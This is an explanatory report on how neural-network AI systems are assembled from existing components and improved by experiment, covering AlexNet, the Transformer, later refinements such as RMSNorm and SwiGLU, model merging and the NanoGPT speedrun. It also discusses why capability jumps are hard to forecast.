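# How AI systems are built by recombination and trial and error, and why capability jumps go unpredicted

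## What AI systems are made of and what counts as an unpredicted jump

Nearly all of today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable numbers. A training program sets these numbers by working through examples. Engineers choose the form of the function and the examples, but they do not write the rules by which the finished system translates a sentence or repairs a piece of code. They also mostly did not derive their own methods from a theory. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), who hope to supply such a theory, describe the methods in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* as "discovered largely through trial and error rather than first principles". This raises the question of whether anyone can tell in advance what the next system will be able to do.

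### How training works

A very simple language model could have the single task of continuing the phrase "The cat sat on the" with either "mat" or "floor". It has one adjustable number, or parameter, θ. It gives "mat" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so the two words are equally likely at θ = 0.

Suppose the next word in the training text is "mat". The loss, which measures the model's error, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that word, so here it is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. A perfect prediction would have a loss of zero. The gradient is the slope of the loss as θ changes. Here it is −0.5, which means that the loss falls as θ rises. Gradient descent reduces the loss by subtracting from θ the gradient times a step size, called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 1, θ goes from 0 to 0.5, the probability of "mat" rises to 0.62 and the loss drops to 0.47. A second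 step takes the probability to 0.71 and the loss to 0.35.

If one in five cats in the training text sits on the floor instead, the probability of "mat" drifts towards 0.8 and hovers there. The average loss can't go below about 0.50, because no value of θ lets the model predict whether "mat" or "floor" comes next. Ordinary text has the same kind of irreducible loss.

A real model works like the toy but is far larger. It consists of layers of units called neurons. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) describes a neuron as adding up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and passing on a signal that depends on the total. The weights are parameters, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. The model spreads its probability over many thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of two. It uses the same update rule as the toy, which Simon and colleagues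 write as θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)), where η is the learning rate and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. They point out that an experimenter can record every weight and every gradient at every step. The model is still hard to analyze because it has so many parts and because of the way they interact.

Developers build AI systems in stages. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the model learns to predict a huge body of data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts. In post-training, developers fine-tune the model on chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct, such as the answer to a sum. Finally, they wrap the model in a harness, software that supplies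 tools, memory and repeated attempts. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system built around several models.

Researchers test what the result can do by running it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score and the loss do not always change together. If a benchmark for the cat model counts only whether "mat" is the likelier word, the score changes from wrong to right as θ crosses zero, then stays the same as the loss continues to improve. Results on tests before release also do not reliably predict how a system performs in real work, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap".

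### What an engineer can change

An engineer who wants a better model can alter its components and their arrangement, the training recipe, or the amount of compute and data.

A component is a separable part, such as an attention layer, which lets the model weigh some earlier words more heavily than others when it predicts the next word. The arrangement of the components is the architecture. Most leading models use the transformer, an architecture built around attention. The LSTM, which the transformer displaced in language work, reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. The recipe is how training proceeds, including the optimizer (the variant of gradient descent), the schedule for changing the learning rate, and the filter that selects which web pages go into the data. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses, counted in FLOP. An engineer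 can use more compute to train a larger model, to train on more data, or both.

These changes usually arrive together, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributes. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured their separate effects by ablation, which means removing or reverting one component at a time. They also built a "Modern Transformer", a "Retro Transformer" with four later refinements undone, and an LSTM, and trained each at a range of sizes to compare the designs at equal compute. Most single refinements reduced the compute needed by less than half. The transformers in the scaling runs had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the result may not hold for models thousands of times larger.

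### Compute-equivalent gain

Very different changes can be compared by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would be needed to get the same improvement without the change. Suppose a model trained with 10²¹ FLOP answers 60% of a benchmark's questions. Engineers make a change, train again with the same compute, and the score rises to 66%. Without the change, they would have needed 5 × 10²¹ FLOP to reach 66%, so its compute-equivalent gain is 5, or a fivefold saving.

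The definition comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Researchers measure performance with compute C, first without the change and then with it. They then estimate C′, the compute the unchanged method would need to match the second result, and divide C′ by C. The unchanged method must use its compute as well as it can at both C and C′, otherwise the ratio includes gains from fixing inefficient use of compute.

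The number is useful, but it is easy to read too much into it. It depends on the test as well as the change. Davidson and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning a model on carefully cleaned scientific text gave a gain of about 5 on science and engineering benchmarks and more than 67 on mathematics. They worked from other researchers' published results and do not claim high confidence in any single figure. Gains also don't multiply when improvements are combined. Gundlach and colleagues found that the improvements they studied, including the move from the LSTM to the transformer, gave a combined gain of 7.9 times, while the product of the separate estimates was 21.7. A gain can also depend on how much compute the run uses, so they treat it as a function of compute. An improvement whose gain changes with compute is called scale-dependent.

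### Three things people mean by an unpredicted jump

People who say an AI ability "came out of nowhere" may mean that progress broke with its past trend, that the ability rose sharply as models got bigger, or that forecasters had thought it unlikely.

A trend break is a departure from how a metric has been changing over time. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, measures such breaks in years of past progress. In the example from its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development now takes it to 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group reports discontinuities of ten years or more, and calls one "robust" only if a researcher judges that there was a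 clear trend to depart from.

Large jumps in technological progress do happen. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, lists ten events with robust jumps equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, and 53 that were smaller or less robust. The researchers searched specifically for discontinuous cases, so the list doesn't show how often such jumps occur. Ten years of progress is also a high threshold. A 2007 jump in computer chess, used as an illustration in AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, fell short of it at a bit over five years. The measured size of a jump also depends on the choice of metric and on a judgment about the earlier trend.

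A sharp rise in score with model size can be identified without knowing when any model was released. Researchers train models of one design at several sizes and plot the score against size. The usual example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, the 13-billion version 8% of the time and the 175-billion version 80%. Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it.

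A forecasting miss occurs when someone gives an outcome a low probability and it happens. Whether a result counts as a miss depends on the forecaster's expectations, so the same result may surprise one forecaster but not another. One miss proves little, since events that deserve a probability of 5% should happen one time in twenty.

Each of the three can turn up without the other two. The curves below are invented.

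| Invented case | Best score, year by year | Scores of successively larger models of one design | Probability forecasters gave to the final year's score or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend break only | 20, 22, 24, 26, 50 | 26, 32, 38, 44, 50 | 90% |
| Sharp rise with size only | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 1, 1, 2, 10, 80 | 90% |
| Forecasting miss only | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 5% |

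In the top row, each doubling of compute adds six points. Laboratories had been doubling their compute every three years, so scores rose two points a year. Then one laboratory used sixteen times as much compute as anyone before it, and the score rose 24 points in one year, a gain that would have taken twelve years at the earlier rate. The score still matched the trend with compute exactly, and forecasters who had read about the compute budget predicted the jump.

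In the middle row, a new family of language models goes from useless to very good at a task as the models get larger. Other kinds of software had already been improving at the task by ten points a year, so the best score overall stays on trend. Forecasters expected the new family's jump because a rival's models had improved in the same way a year earlier.

The bottom row is smooth however one plots it. The line did not flatten, though the forecasters had expected it to because they were convinced that training data was about to run out.

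Real cases often fit more than one meaning of "jump", and people use evidence for one meaning to support another. For example, GPT-3's addition scores rise steeply with model size. That alone doesn't show a break in the history of machine arithmetic, since pocket calculators had been adding perfectly for decades. It also doesn't show that a careful forecaster would have missed the rise.

### The claim, and what it depends on

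This report examines the view that AI advances by tinkering, so its breakthroughs cannot be forecast. Many researchers say something close to it. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* opens with two OpenAI researchers who were trying to teach a model to add. The model memorised the sums in its training data and failed on new ones. Then the researchers accidentally left some runs going for days instead of hours, and the model learned to add. Mikhail Belkin, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told the magazine that without a fundamental theory it is "very hard to have any idea what we can expect". Havlík's philosophical version is "creation without understanding", in which engineers know exactly what each neuron does but cannot derive from that what the whole network will be able to do.

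That may well be right about derivation, but a field with little theory can still have curves that people can extend to make predictions. Kepler could predict where Mars would be next year without knowing why planets move as they do, and Simon and colleagues list his laws among many in physics that began as observed regularities and were explained only later. How much of the claim holds then depends on two things.

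Simon and colleagues say that theory plays little part in the daily practice of building AI systems, but they point to exceptions. In a standard set-up, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, so a rate tuned on a small model is wrong for a big one. The maximal update parameterization, which comes from theory, rescales the network so that the best rate hardly changes and engineers can tune it on a small model. Strictly, the mathematics holds for infinitely wide networks, and it does not fully explain why the method works so well on real ones. Developers also use scaling laws to divide compute between model size and data. These are fitted formulas that give loss as a function of compute, model size or data, and no theory yet reliably predicts their exponents before someone has measured them. Neither tool helps an engineer choose which new component to try next, and the claim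 that AI systems are built by trial and error is most plausible for breakthroughs that come from new components.

The other is which quantity is being forecast. Ganguli and colleagues argue that scaling laws have turned improving overall loss from "artisanal trial-and-error" into something closer to ordinary engineering, where a developer can calculate in advance what a given result will cost. They think no such calculation is possible for a specific ability, and they compare overall loss to seasonal averages and specific abilities to daily weather. Any one task is a tiny part of everything a model predicts, so performance on it can change abruptly while the average changes smoothly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the more guarded claim that new capabilities "sometimes" emerge unpredictably.

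Ganguli and colleagues also point out that a language model accepts any input, and that some of its abilities stay unknown, even to its developers, until someone happens to type a prompt that brings them out. Better curve-fitting would not help predict these abilities, because an ability that nobody has thought to test has no earlier scores to extrapolate from.

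## How new architectures are assembled from existing components

AlexNet, a 2012 design for recognising objects in photographs, and the Transformer, a 2017 design for translating between languages, did much to shape today's AI systems. Most of their parts came from earlier work, some of it decades old.

### AlexNet

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet at the University of Toronto for the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program got a photograph wrong if the correct label was not among its five best guesses. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%, and the runner-up's was 26.2%. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper with a new prologue) reports that the 15.3% came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two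 of which had also trained on a larger collection of ImageNet photographs. A single network had an error rate of about 18.2%, which would still have won by eight percentage points.

The dates below for the chips and the photographs come from Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, and the other dates come from the works that Krizhevsky and colleagues cite.

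| Part | What it does | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layers | Slide the same small filters across the whole image, so a network needs far fewer parameters | Kunihiko Fukushima, 1980; Yann LeCun's digit reader, 1990 |
| Backpropagation | Works back from the output to find the gradient for every weight | Versions from the 1970s; a 1986 paper made it popular |
| ReLU | Replaces a neuron's total x with max(0, x) | Vinod Nair and Hinton, 2010 |
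| Dropout | Switches off each neuron with probability 0.5 at each training step | Hinton's group, 2012 |
| Graphics processors | Do many small calculations at once | Nvidia opened them to general programs with CUDA, announced in 2006 |
| ImageNet | Supplies labelled photographs, 1.2 million of them for the competition | Fei-Fei Li's group, 2009 |

AlexNet's parts depended on one another. The network had 60 million parameters, and a network that large can memorise a small set of photographs without learning anything that helps it with new ones. ImageNet's size made memorising harder. So did dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training so that the network can't depend on particular combinations of them. The team also trained on shifted and mirrored copies of each photograph, and they write that they would otherwise have had to use much smaller networks.

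Training the network took five or six days on two gaming graphics cards, and would have taken much longer without ReLU. Earlier networks used functions such as tanh, which flattens out for large inputs. At an input of 3, its slope is only about 0.01, so the gradient almost vanishes and the weights hardly change. ReLU has a slope of 1 for any positive input. In a test on a smaller network, ReLU reached the same training error six times faster than tanh.

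The team also added components of its own, including fast code for graphics cards and a way to split one network across two of them. Most single features had a small measured effect. Letting neighbouring pooling units (which summarise small patches of the image) overlap cut the five-guess error by 0.3 points, and normalizing the neurons' outputs cut it by 1.2. AlexNet's layout differed little from that of LeCun's 1990s networks, according to Understanding AI, but AlexNet was far larger. It had eight layers and a thousand times as many parameters as a network LeCun described in 1998, which had seven layers and 60,000 parameters.

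Few people expected AlexNet's success. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that most vision researchers believed a vision system had to be designed by hand, from a detailed understanding of the task. At about the time of AlexNet, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and so, in the reviewers' view, gave no insight into how to design such a system. This account comes from the researchers who were proved right, but the doubts were widespread. A mentor told Li that she had taken the ImageNet idea "way too far", and downloads of CUDA fell for three years after 2009. The ImageNet winners of 2010 and 2011 used methods other than neural networks and made only slight progress, so Li began to wonder whether the dataset was too much for most algorithms.

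The sceptics also had evidence. LeCun's networks could read cheques by the mid-1990s, but neural networks did badly on larger and more complex images. Many people concluded that deep networks were too hard to train. Krizhevsky and colleagues now think the networks had lacked labelled data and computing power. Nobody could have settled this in the 1990s, because the chips and photographs needed for the test did not yet exist.

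### The Transformer

The leading translation systems of 2016 were recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which read a sentence one token at a time. Many also used attention, which Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had added to a recurrent translator in 2014 so that it could look back at any word of the original sentence. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed the recurrence and kept the attention. It also used residual connections from a 2015 paper on image recognition, layer normalization from a 2016 paper, and dropout.

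Recurrent networks were slow to train because they couldn't process the fiftieth token until they had processed the forty-ninth, however many chips were available. An attention layer processes all the positions together during training. It also connects any two tokens directly, whereas in a recurrent network information from the first token has to be preserved through 49 steps to reach the fiftieth. But an attention layer compares every token with every other, so for n tokens, each represented by d numbers, the work grows as n²d, compared with nd² for a recurrent layer. With d = 512, and ignoring constant factors, attention needs about a tenth as much arithmetic as recurrence for a 50-token sentence, but roughly a hundred times as much for a 50,000-token document.

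The attention formula is:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k)V

The model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value, which are the rows of Q, K and V. The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, and each dot product is a score for how much one token should draw on another. Softmax exponentiates each token's scores and divides them by their total, which gives positive weights that add up to one. Multiplying these weights by V gives each token a weighted average of the values.

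Suppose the keys have four entries (d_k = 4) and a token's query has a dot product of 4 with one key and 0 with another. Dividing both by √4 gives scores of 2 and 0, and softmax turns those into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The token's new vector is 0.88 times the first key's value vector plus 0.12 times the second's.

Without the division the weights would be 0.98 and 0.02. This imbalance gets worse with longer keys. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k. At the Transformer's d_k of 64, a typical score has a magnitude of about 8, and a gap of 8 between two scores would give one token 99.97% of the weight. Softmax is almost flat there, so the gradient nearly disappears. Vaswani and colleagues only "suspect" that this is why the division helps. Other researchers had already found that dot-product attention performed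 worse than another version when keys were long, and Vaswani and colleagues developed their explanation and remedy from that result.

One block of the original Transformer takes a list of token vectors x and computes:

y = LayerNorm(x + MultiHead(x))

z = LayerNorm(y + FFN(y))

MultiHead runs attention eight times in parallel, each with different learned matrices, then joins the eight results and multiplies them by one more matrix. Each run, called a "head", can pick out a different relation between words. The residual connection adds the layer's input, x, to its output, so the layer can correct its input instead of rebuilding it. It also gives gradients a direct path back through the network. LayerNorm keeps the numbers in a steady range by taking each token's vector, subtracting the mean of its entries, dividing by their standard deviation, and applying a learned scale and shift.

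FFN is a small feed-forward network that works on each token separately: FFN(y) = max(0, yW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂. It expands the token's 512 numbers to 2,048, applies ReLU and shrinks the result back to 512. Attention moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward network then processes the information gathered at each token.

The full translator had six such blocks to read the source sentence and six more, with an extra attention step, to write the translation. In the writing half, the model sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity, so softmax gives them zero weight and no token can draw on the words after it. Most later language models keep only this half. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the model adds a pattern of sine and cosine values to each token's vector to mark its position.

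The Transformer was meant to translate better and train faster, and it did both. On English-to-German translation, the larger version scored 28.4 on BLEU, which measures a translation's overlap with human ones. The best earlier system, a combination of several networks, scored 26.4 and used an estimated three times as much training compute or more. The Transformer also did well at parsing English sentences, but it did not beat the best specialised parser trained on the same data.

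Vaswani and colleagues planned to extend the Transformer to images, audio and video, so they expected it to be useful beyond translation. They did not claim that a Transformer trained only to continue text would answer questions or write programs. Gundlach and colleagues later found that the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with compute, which Vaswani and colleagues had not predicted either.

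### What later engineers replaced

The blocks in current language models still have the 2017 outline, though engineers have replaced much of what is inside them.

Pre-normalization moves LayerNorm from after the residual addition, where the original transformer block applies it, to before each sublayer. The new block computes x + Sublayer(LayerNorm(x)), where the sublayer is attention or the feed-forward network. This leaves a path from input to output with no normalization on it. The original arrangement needed a warm-up, in which the learning rate starts near zero and rises over thousands of steps. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) gives a mathematical reason: before training starts, the gradients near the output of the original design are large, so big early steps make training unstable. Researchers had already proposed pre-normalization, so the design did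 not come from this theory. However, the theory suggested that pre-normalized models could do without warm-up, and experiments confirmed this. Although pre-normalized models are easier to train, *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) describes a way to stabilise the original arrangement so that it outperforms pre-normalization.

RMSNorm, which Biao Zhang and Rico Sennrich proposed in 2019, simplifies LayerNorm by skipping the subtraction of the mean and dividing by the root mean square of the entries. Before any learned scaling, LayerNorm turns the vector (1, 3) into (−1, 1), while RMSNorm turns it into about (0.45, 1.34). Zhang and Sennrich guessed that LayerNorm helps by controlling the size of the numbers and that centring them is unnecessary. In their experiments, RMSNorm did about as well as LayerNorm and took less time.

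Rotary position embedding, which Jianlin Su and colleagues proposed in 2021, replaces the added sine and cosine pattern. The model takes the entries of each query and key in pairs, treats each pair as an arrow on a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. The dot product of two arrows depends only on their lengths and the angle between them. If both tokens move 100 places along, both arrows turn by the same extra amount and the score stays the same. Vaswani and colleagues had chosen their pattern because they hoped the model would easily learn to use relative positions. Rotation guarantees that the score depends on relative position, even before training.

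SwiGLU replaces the feed-forward network's ReLU. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, took gated linear units, which other researchers had introduced in 2016, and crossed them with several newer activation functions. In a gated layer the model multiplies its input by two separate matrices, passes one of the results through an activation function, and multiplies the two together entry by entry. One result therefore controls how much of the other gets through. With the Swish function, z/(1 + e^(−z)), the layer becomes:

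FFN(x) = (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV)W₂

where ⊗ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Because the layer has three matrices instead of two, Shazeer cut its inner width from 3,072 to 2,048, which keeps the number of parameters the same.

The gated unit with Swish did better than either component alone. After a full training run, the ReLU version had a loss of 1.677, and Swish without a gate was slightly worse, at 1.683. The original gated unit reached 1.663, the gated unit with Swish reached 1.636, and a gated unit with another activation function, GELU, reached 1.633. Each full run was done only once, so the last two are too close to rank, but both also beat ReLU in shorter repeated runs, by much more than the variation between runs. Shazeer offered no explanation, writing "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence".

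The result held up when other researchers repeated it. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) compares many variants in a single code base, where SwiGLU lowered the loss from 1.865 to 1.806. Other changes did worse, including the Evolved Transformer, a design found by automated search, which had a loss of 1.890 but used somewhat less computation. A lower loss did not guarantee better results on every task. A model with a ReLU-gated layer had a lower loss than the unmodified Transformer but answered fewer questions correctly on one test.

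An explanation for gating came six years after Shazeer's paper. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies very wide two-layer networks, using an approximation in which a matrix called the neural tangent kernel governs training. When the matrix's condition number κ (its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest) is large, the network learns some patterns in the data much more slowly than others. In the worst case, each step multiplies the remaining training loss by 1 − 1/κ. Cutting the loss to a thousandth then takes about 690 steps if κ is 100, but only 66 if κ is 10.

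For n training examples with d random features each, Lyu and colleagues show that κ grows in proportion to n/d without the gate and n/d² with it, so gated networks should train faster. In experiments on real models, they also found that gating hardly changed the gap between performance on training data and on new data, so most of the benefit seems to come from faster training. The proof covers only two-layer networks with random inputs, which differ greatly from a full language model. This explanation of why SwiGLU works is plausible, but it came after SwiGLU was already standard in open models.

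Mixture of experts replaces one feed-forward network with many, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores. This lets the model have many more parameters without doing much more arithmetic per token. The idea dates from 1991, and in 2017 Shazeer and others used it in a large recurrent network. *Attention Is All You Need* reports that the Transformer outperformed that network. Engineers later added mixture of experts to the Transformer. In the 2021 comparison, one such model, the Switch Transformer, had five times as many parameters as the standard Transformer and used 6% more operations. Its loss was 1.775, against 1.865 for the standard model.

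DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, combines nearly all of these. Open-weight means that anyone can download the model's trained parameters. Newer models have overtaken it since its release in December 2024, but its technical report describes the design in unusual detail.

| Component of DeepSeek-V3 | What it does | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair tokens | Build a vocabulary from frequent fragments of text | Adapted for translation in 2015 |
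| Residual connections | Add each layer's input to its output | Image recognition, 2015 |
| RMSNorm, placed before each sublayer | Keeps the numbers in a steady range | 2019 |
| Multi-head latent attention | Compresses keys and values so that they take less memory | DeepSeek-V2, 2024 |
| Rotary positions | Make scores depend on relative position | 2021 |
| SwiGLU | Gates the feed-forward layers | 2020 |
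| Mixture of experts | Picks 8 of 256 experts for each token and adds one that is always on | 1991 and 2017; finer division into experts by DeepSeek, 2024 |
| Multi-token prediction | Trains the model to predict more than just the next token | Adapted from work published earlier in 2024 |
| AdamW | Adjusts the step size for each parameter | 2017 |

The model has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek had already used the two components it developed itself, the compressed attention and the finer experts, in its earlier models.

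### Merging trained models

Engineers can also recombine the weights of trained models, most simply by averaging them. Vaswani and colleagues made their base Transformer by averaging the weights of five copies saved ten minutes apart near the end of training. The result is a single network that takes no more computation to run than any one of the copies. AlexNet's builders instead averaged the predictions of seven networks, so they had to run all seven on every photograph.

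Averaging the weights of two networks can also produce a useless model. A network with two ReLU neurons, whose input weights are 1 and −1, can compute the absolute value of x as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). A second network with the same neurons in the opposite order has input weights of −1 and 1 and computes the same function. Averaging the two gives input weights of 0 and 0, so the output is zero for every x. Networks trained separately from different random starting points have this problem on a much larger scale, because nothing makes them put the same feature in the same place.

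Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model usually have weights similar enough to be averaged into one working model. In *Model soups* (2022), Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned an image model many times with different settings and averaged the resulting weights. Some of the fine-tuned models made the average worse, so one version of the method adds a model only if accuracy on held-out images does not fall. An average made this way classified 90.94% of ImageNet's test images correctly with a single guess, a record at the time.

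A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after fine-tuning and before it. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues showed in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) that adding the vectors for several tasks to the pretrained weights can produce one model that handles all of them. Subtracting a vector can remove a behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on toxic text and subtracted the resulting vector from the original weights. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little harm to the model's general language modelling.

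Vectors can also interfere with each other. If one task's vector raises a weight by 0.4 and another's lowers it by 0.4, adding them leaves the weight where it started, and both tasks lose the change. Because weights interact, it is hard to tell how much this matters until someone tests the merged model.

In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024), Takuya Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI used a program to find and test ways of merging models. The program proposes a recipe that sets how much each parent model contributes to each layer, builds the merged model and scores it on sample problems. It then generates new recipes similar to the ones that scored best. It can also search for ways to route a token through some layers of one model and then some of another. In one experiment, the parents were a Japanese language model and two English models fine-tuned for mathematics.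 On school mathematics problems in Japanese, the best parent got 30% right, a model with mixed weights got 52%, and a model with rerouted layers but unmixed weights got 36%.

The rise from 30% to 52% is large for a method that does no gradient training. This kind of improvement was to be expected, since the team picked parents with the two skills that the test needs and had the program search for a mixture that did well on similar problems. But no one could have worked out the recipe in advance. The merged models also kept some of their parents' faults and sometimes gave logically incoherent answers.

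### Reasoned out or found by trying

The reasoning that worked before experiments was mostly about how much computation a design needed and what form that computation took. Without training a model, one can count the sequential steps in a recurrent layer, calculate how many parameters a mixture of experts adds with little extra computation, and work out the effect of rotating queries and keys. The Transformer's central idea also came before the experiments. According to a note in the 2017 paper, Jakob Uszkoreit, one of its eight authors, proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention and started the effort to evaluate it.

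It was much harder to work out how well the trained network would perform. By the team's later account, early versions did no better than LSTM systems. The same note credits another author, Niki Parmar, with building and testing "countless model variants". Some of the choices the team kept could hardly have come from theory. In tests, the smaller model scored 24.9 BLEU with one attention head, 25.8 with eight and 25.4 with 32. The team had an argument for the position pattern, but the model did almost exactly as well with positions it learned.

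In MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017), David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, compared this way of working to engineering before physics. In his analogy, one person builds a bridge that stands, another's falls down until he adds pillars, and then everyone wants pillars. Existing statistical theory about how many examples a learner needs even implied that deep learning's results should not be possible, according to Sejnowski's *The unreasonable effectiveness of deep learning in artificial intelligence* (2020).

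A history of successful components probably makes researchers' advance reasoning look better than it was. Papers usually appear after the experiments, so researchers may have come up with the stated reasons after seeing the results. They also had reasons for the ideas that failed, but few people write histories of those ideas.

Still, AlexNet's builders made one prediction that came true. They wrote in 2012 that faster graphics processors and bigger datasets would be enough to improve their results. By 2015 the error rate of such networks had fallen by another factor of three, although they credit new techniques and deeper networks as well as better hardware. One of those techniques was the residual connection, which the 2012 paper did not anticipate and which the Transformer's builders borrowed in 2017.

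## How an idea is tested, kept or dropped

AI developers usually try an idea on a small model before they risk it on a large one. They train the small model with and without the change, then run ablations to see which parts matter. They repeat the training with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and other random choices in a run. If the gain holds up, they test the change at several larger sizes and may then put it into the main training run. Large laboratories do most of this in private, but a contest called the NanoGPT speedrun has left a public record of the early steps.

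### The NanoGPT speedrun

In one contest, entrants train a small language model as fast as they can on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text, which is roughly equivalent to picking each token from 27 equally likely options. The target comes from Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, whose reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model reached it in 45 minutes in May 2024.

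Jordan (2024), who runs the contest, gives its rules in *Modded-NanoGPT*. Contestants may not alter the stream of training or test text. Because the loss varies from run to run, they must submit enough runs to show that the average is 3.28 or lower at p < 0.01, so a program whose true average was above 3.28 would pass less than one time in a hundred. In early 2025 Jordan also banned some compiler settings that saved seconds of training but could add half an hour of untimed preparation, though contestants may change almost anything else.

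| Date | Record before | Record after | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | – | 45 min | Karpathy's code |
| June 2024 | 45 min | 31.4 min | Rotary positions, better learning rate |
| October 2024 | 31.4 min | 24.9 min | Muon optimizer |
| October 2024 | 22.3 min | 15.2 min | Several small changes to the architecture |
| November 2024 | 7.2 min | 5.03 min | Attention limited to nearby tokens, with a new library |
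| January 2025 | 3.14 min | 2.99 min | Merged attention weights and other adjustments |
| By May 2026 | 81.8 s | 81.2 s | Exclusive self-attention |
| By October 2026 | 67.6 s | 39.9 s | At least six changes at once |
| October 2026 | 39.9 s | 6.7 s (claimed) | Hints from a lookup table |

Brunborg (2026) claims the 6.7-second time in *N-gram hinted language modeling*. His list of earlier records shows irregular progress. Of the 75 records from January 2025 through the 39.9-second record, about three-quarters cut the time by 2% or less. The record stayed near three minutes for half of 2025, then fell by 20% in three months. A forecast that extended the usual small steps would have been far off for the last two rows of the table.

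Brunborg used the computer's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a table from 37 billion tokens of text. The table lists which tokens have followed each short sequence. The model receives the most common ones as hints and learns how much weight to give them. Most of the overall gain came from everyday phrases, but the loss also fell from between 3.4 and 4.6 to below 0.2 on some passages that appear only a few times in the text, including one from *Moby-Dick*. The contest measures only the loss and the time, and a model that reaches a loss of 3.28 by looking up phrases may not have the same abilities as one that reaches it without the table.

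### Muon and other changes that cut the time

AdamW, the usual optimizer, adjusts the step separately for each weight. Muon instead treats the gradients for a whole layer as a matrix. This matrix may be far stronger in some directions than in others, so an ordinary step moves the weights mostly along the few strongest directions. Muon makes the directions nearly equal in strength before taking the step.

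To do this it scales the matrix to an overall size of 1 and repeats the following calculation five times:

X ← 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

The strength of a matrix in each of its main directions is called a singular value. Each round replaces a singular value s with 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. For example, singular values of 0.995 and 0.1 become 0.70 and 0.71 after five rounds. An exact method would make both equal to 1, but Jordan's team found by experiment that anything between about 0.7 and 1.1 worked well enough, and the rougher calculation needs fewer rounds.

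Muon came from both theory and experiment. The iteration it uses goes back to a 1933 paper by Günther Schulz. In 2024 Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse suggested using it in an existing optimizer, Shampoo, and a draft of their paper prompted Jordan's team to try it. The team then settled many of the details through experiments in another speedrun, which used small images. According to Jordan, Muon needs about a third less training text than Adam to reach the same loss and adds less than 2% to the running time.

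Most of the other early gains came from published work, including the rotary positions described in the previous section and two of the changes behind the 15.2-minute record. Those two changes were QK-norm, which rescales queries and keys so that attention scores can't become very large, and ReLU², which squares the output of ReLU. For the 5.03-minute record, a contestant adopted FlexAttention, a new tool in the PyTorch software library that let the program process 64,000 tokens in one sequence while each token attended only to some of the others.

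Some changes did little more than adjust a number. The speedrun had borrowed "softcapping" from Google's Gemma 2 model. This technique replaces each raw output score z with c × tanh(z/c) to keep it between −c and c. Lowering c from 30 to 15 cut the record from 3.57 to 3.40 minutes. Later contestants also combined existing ideas. For example, bigram hash embedding, which combines a 2017 idea with one from DeepSeek, assigns each pair of neighbouring tokens to a row in a table and adds that row's numbers to the model's layers. It cut the time from 104.9 to 99.3 seconds.

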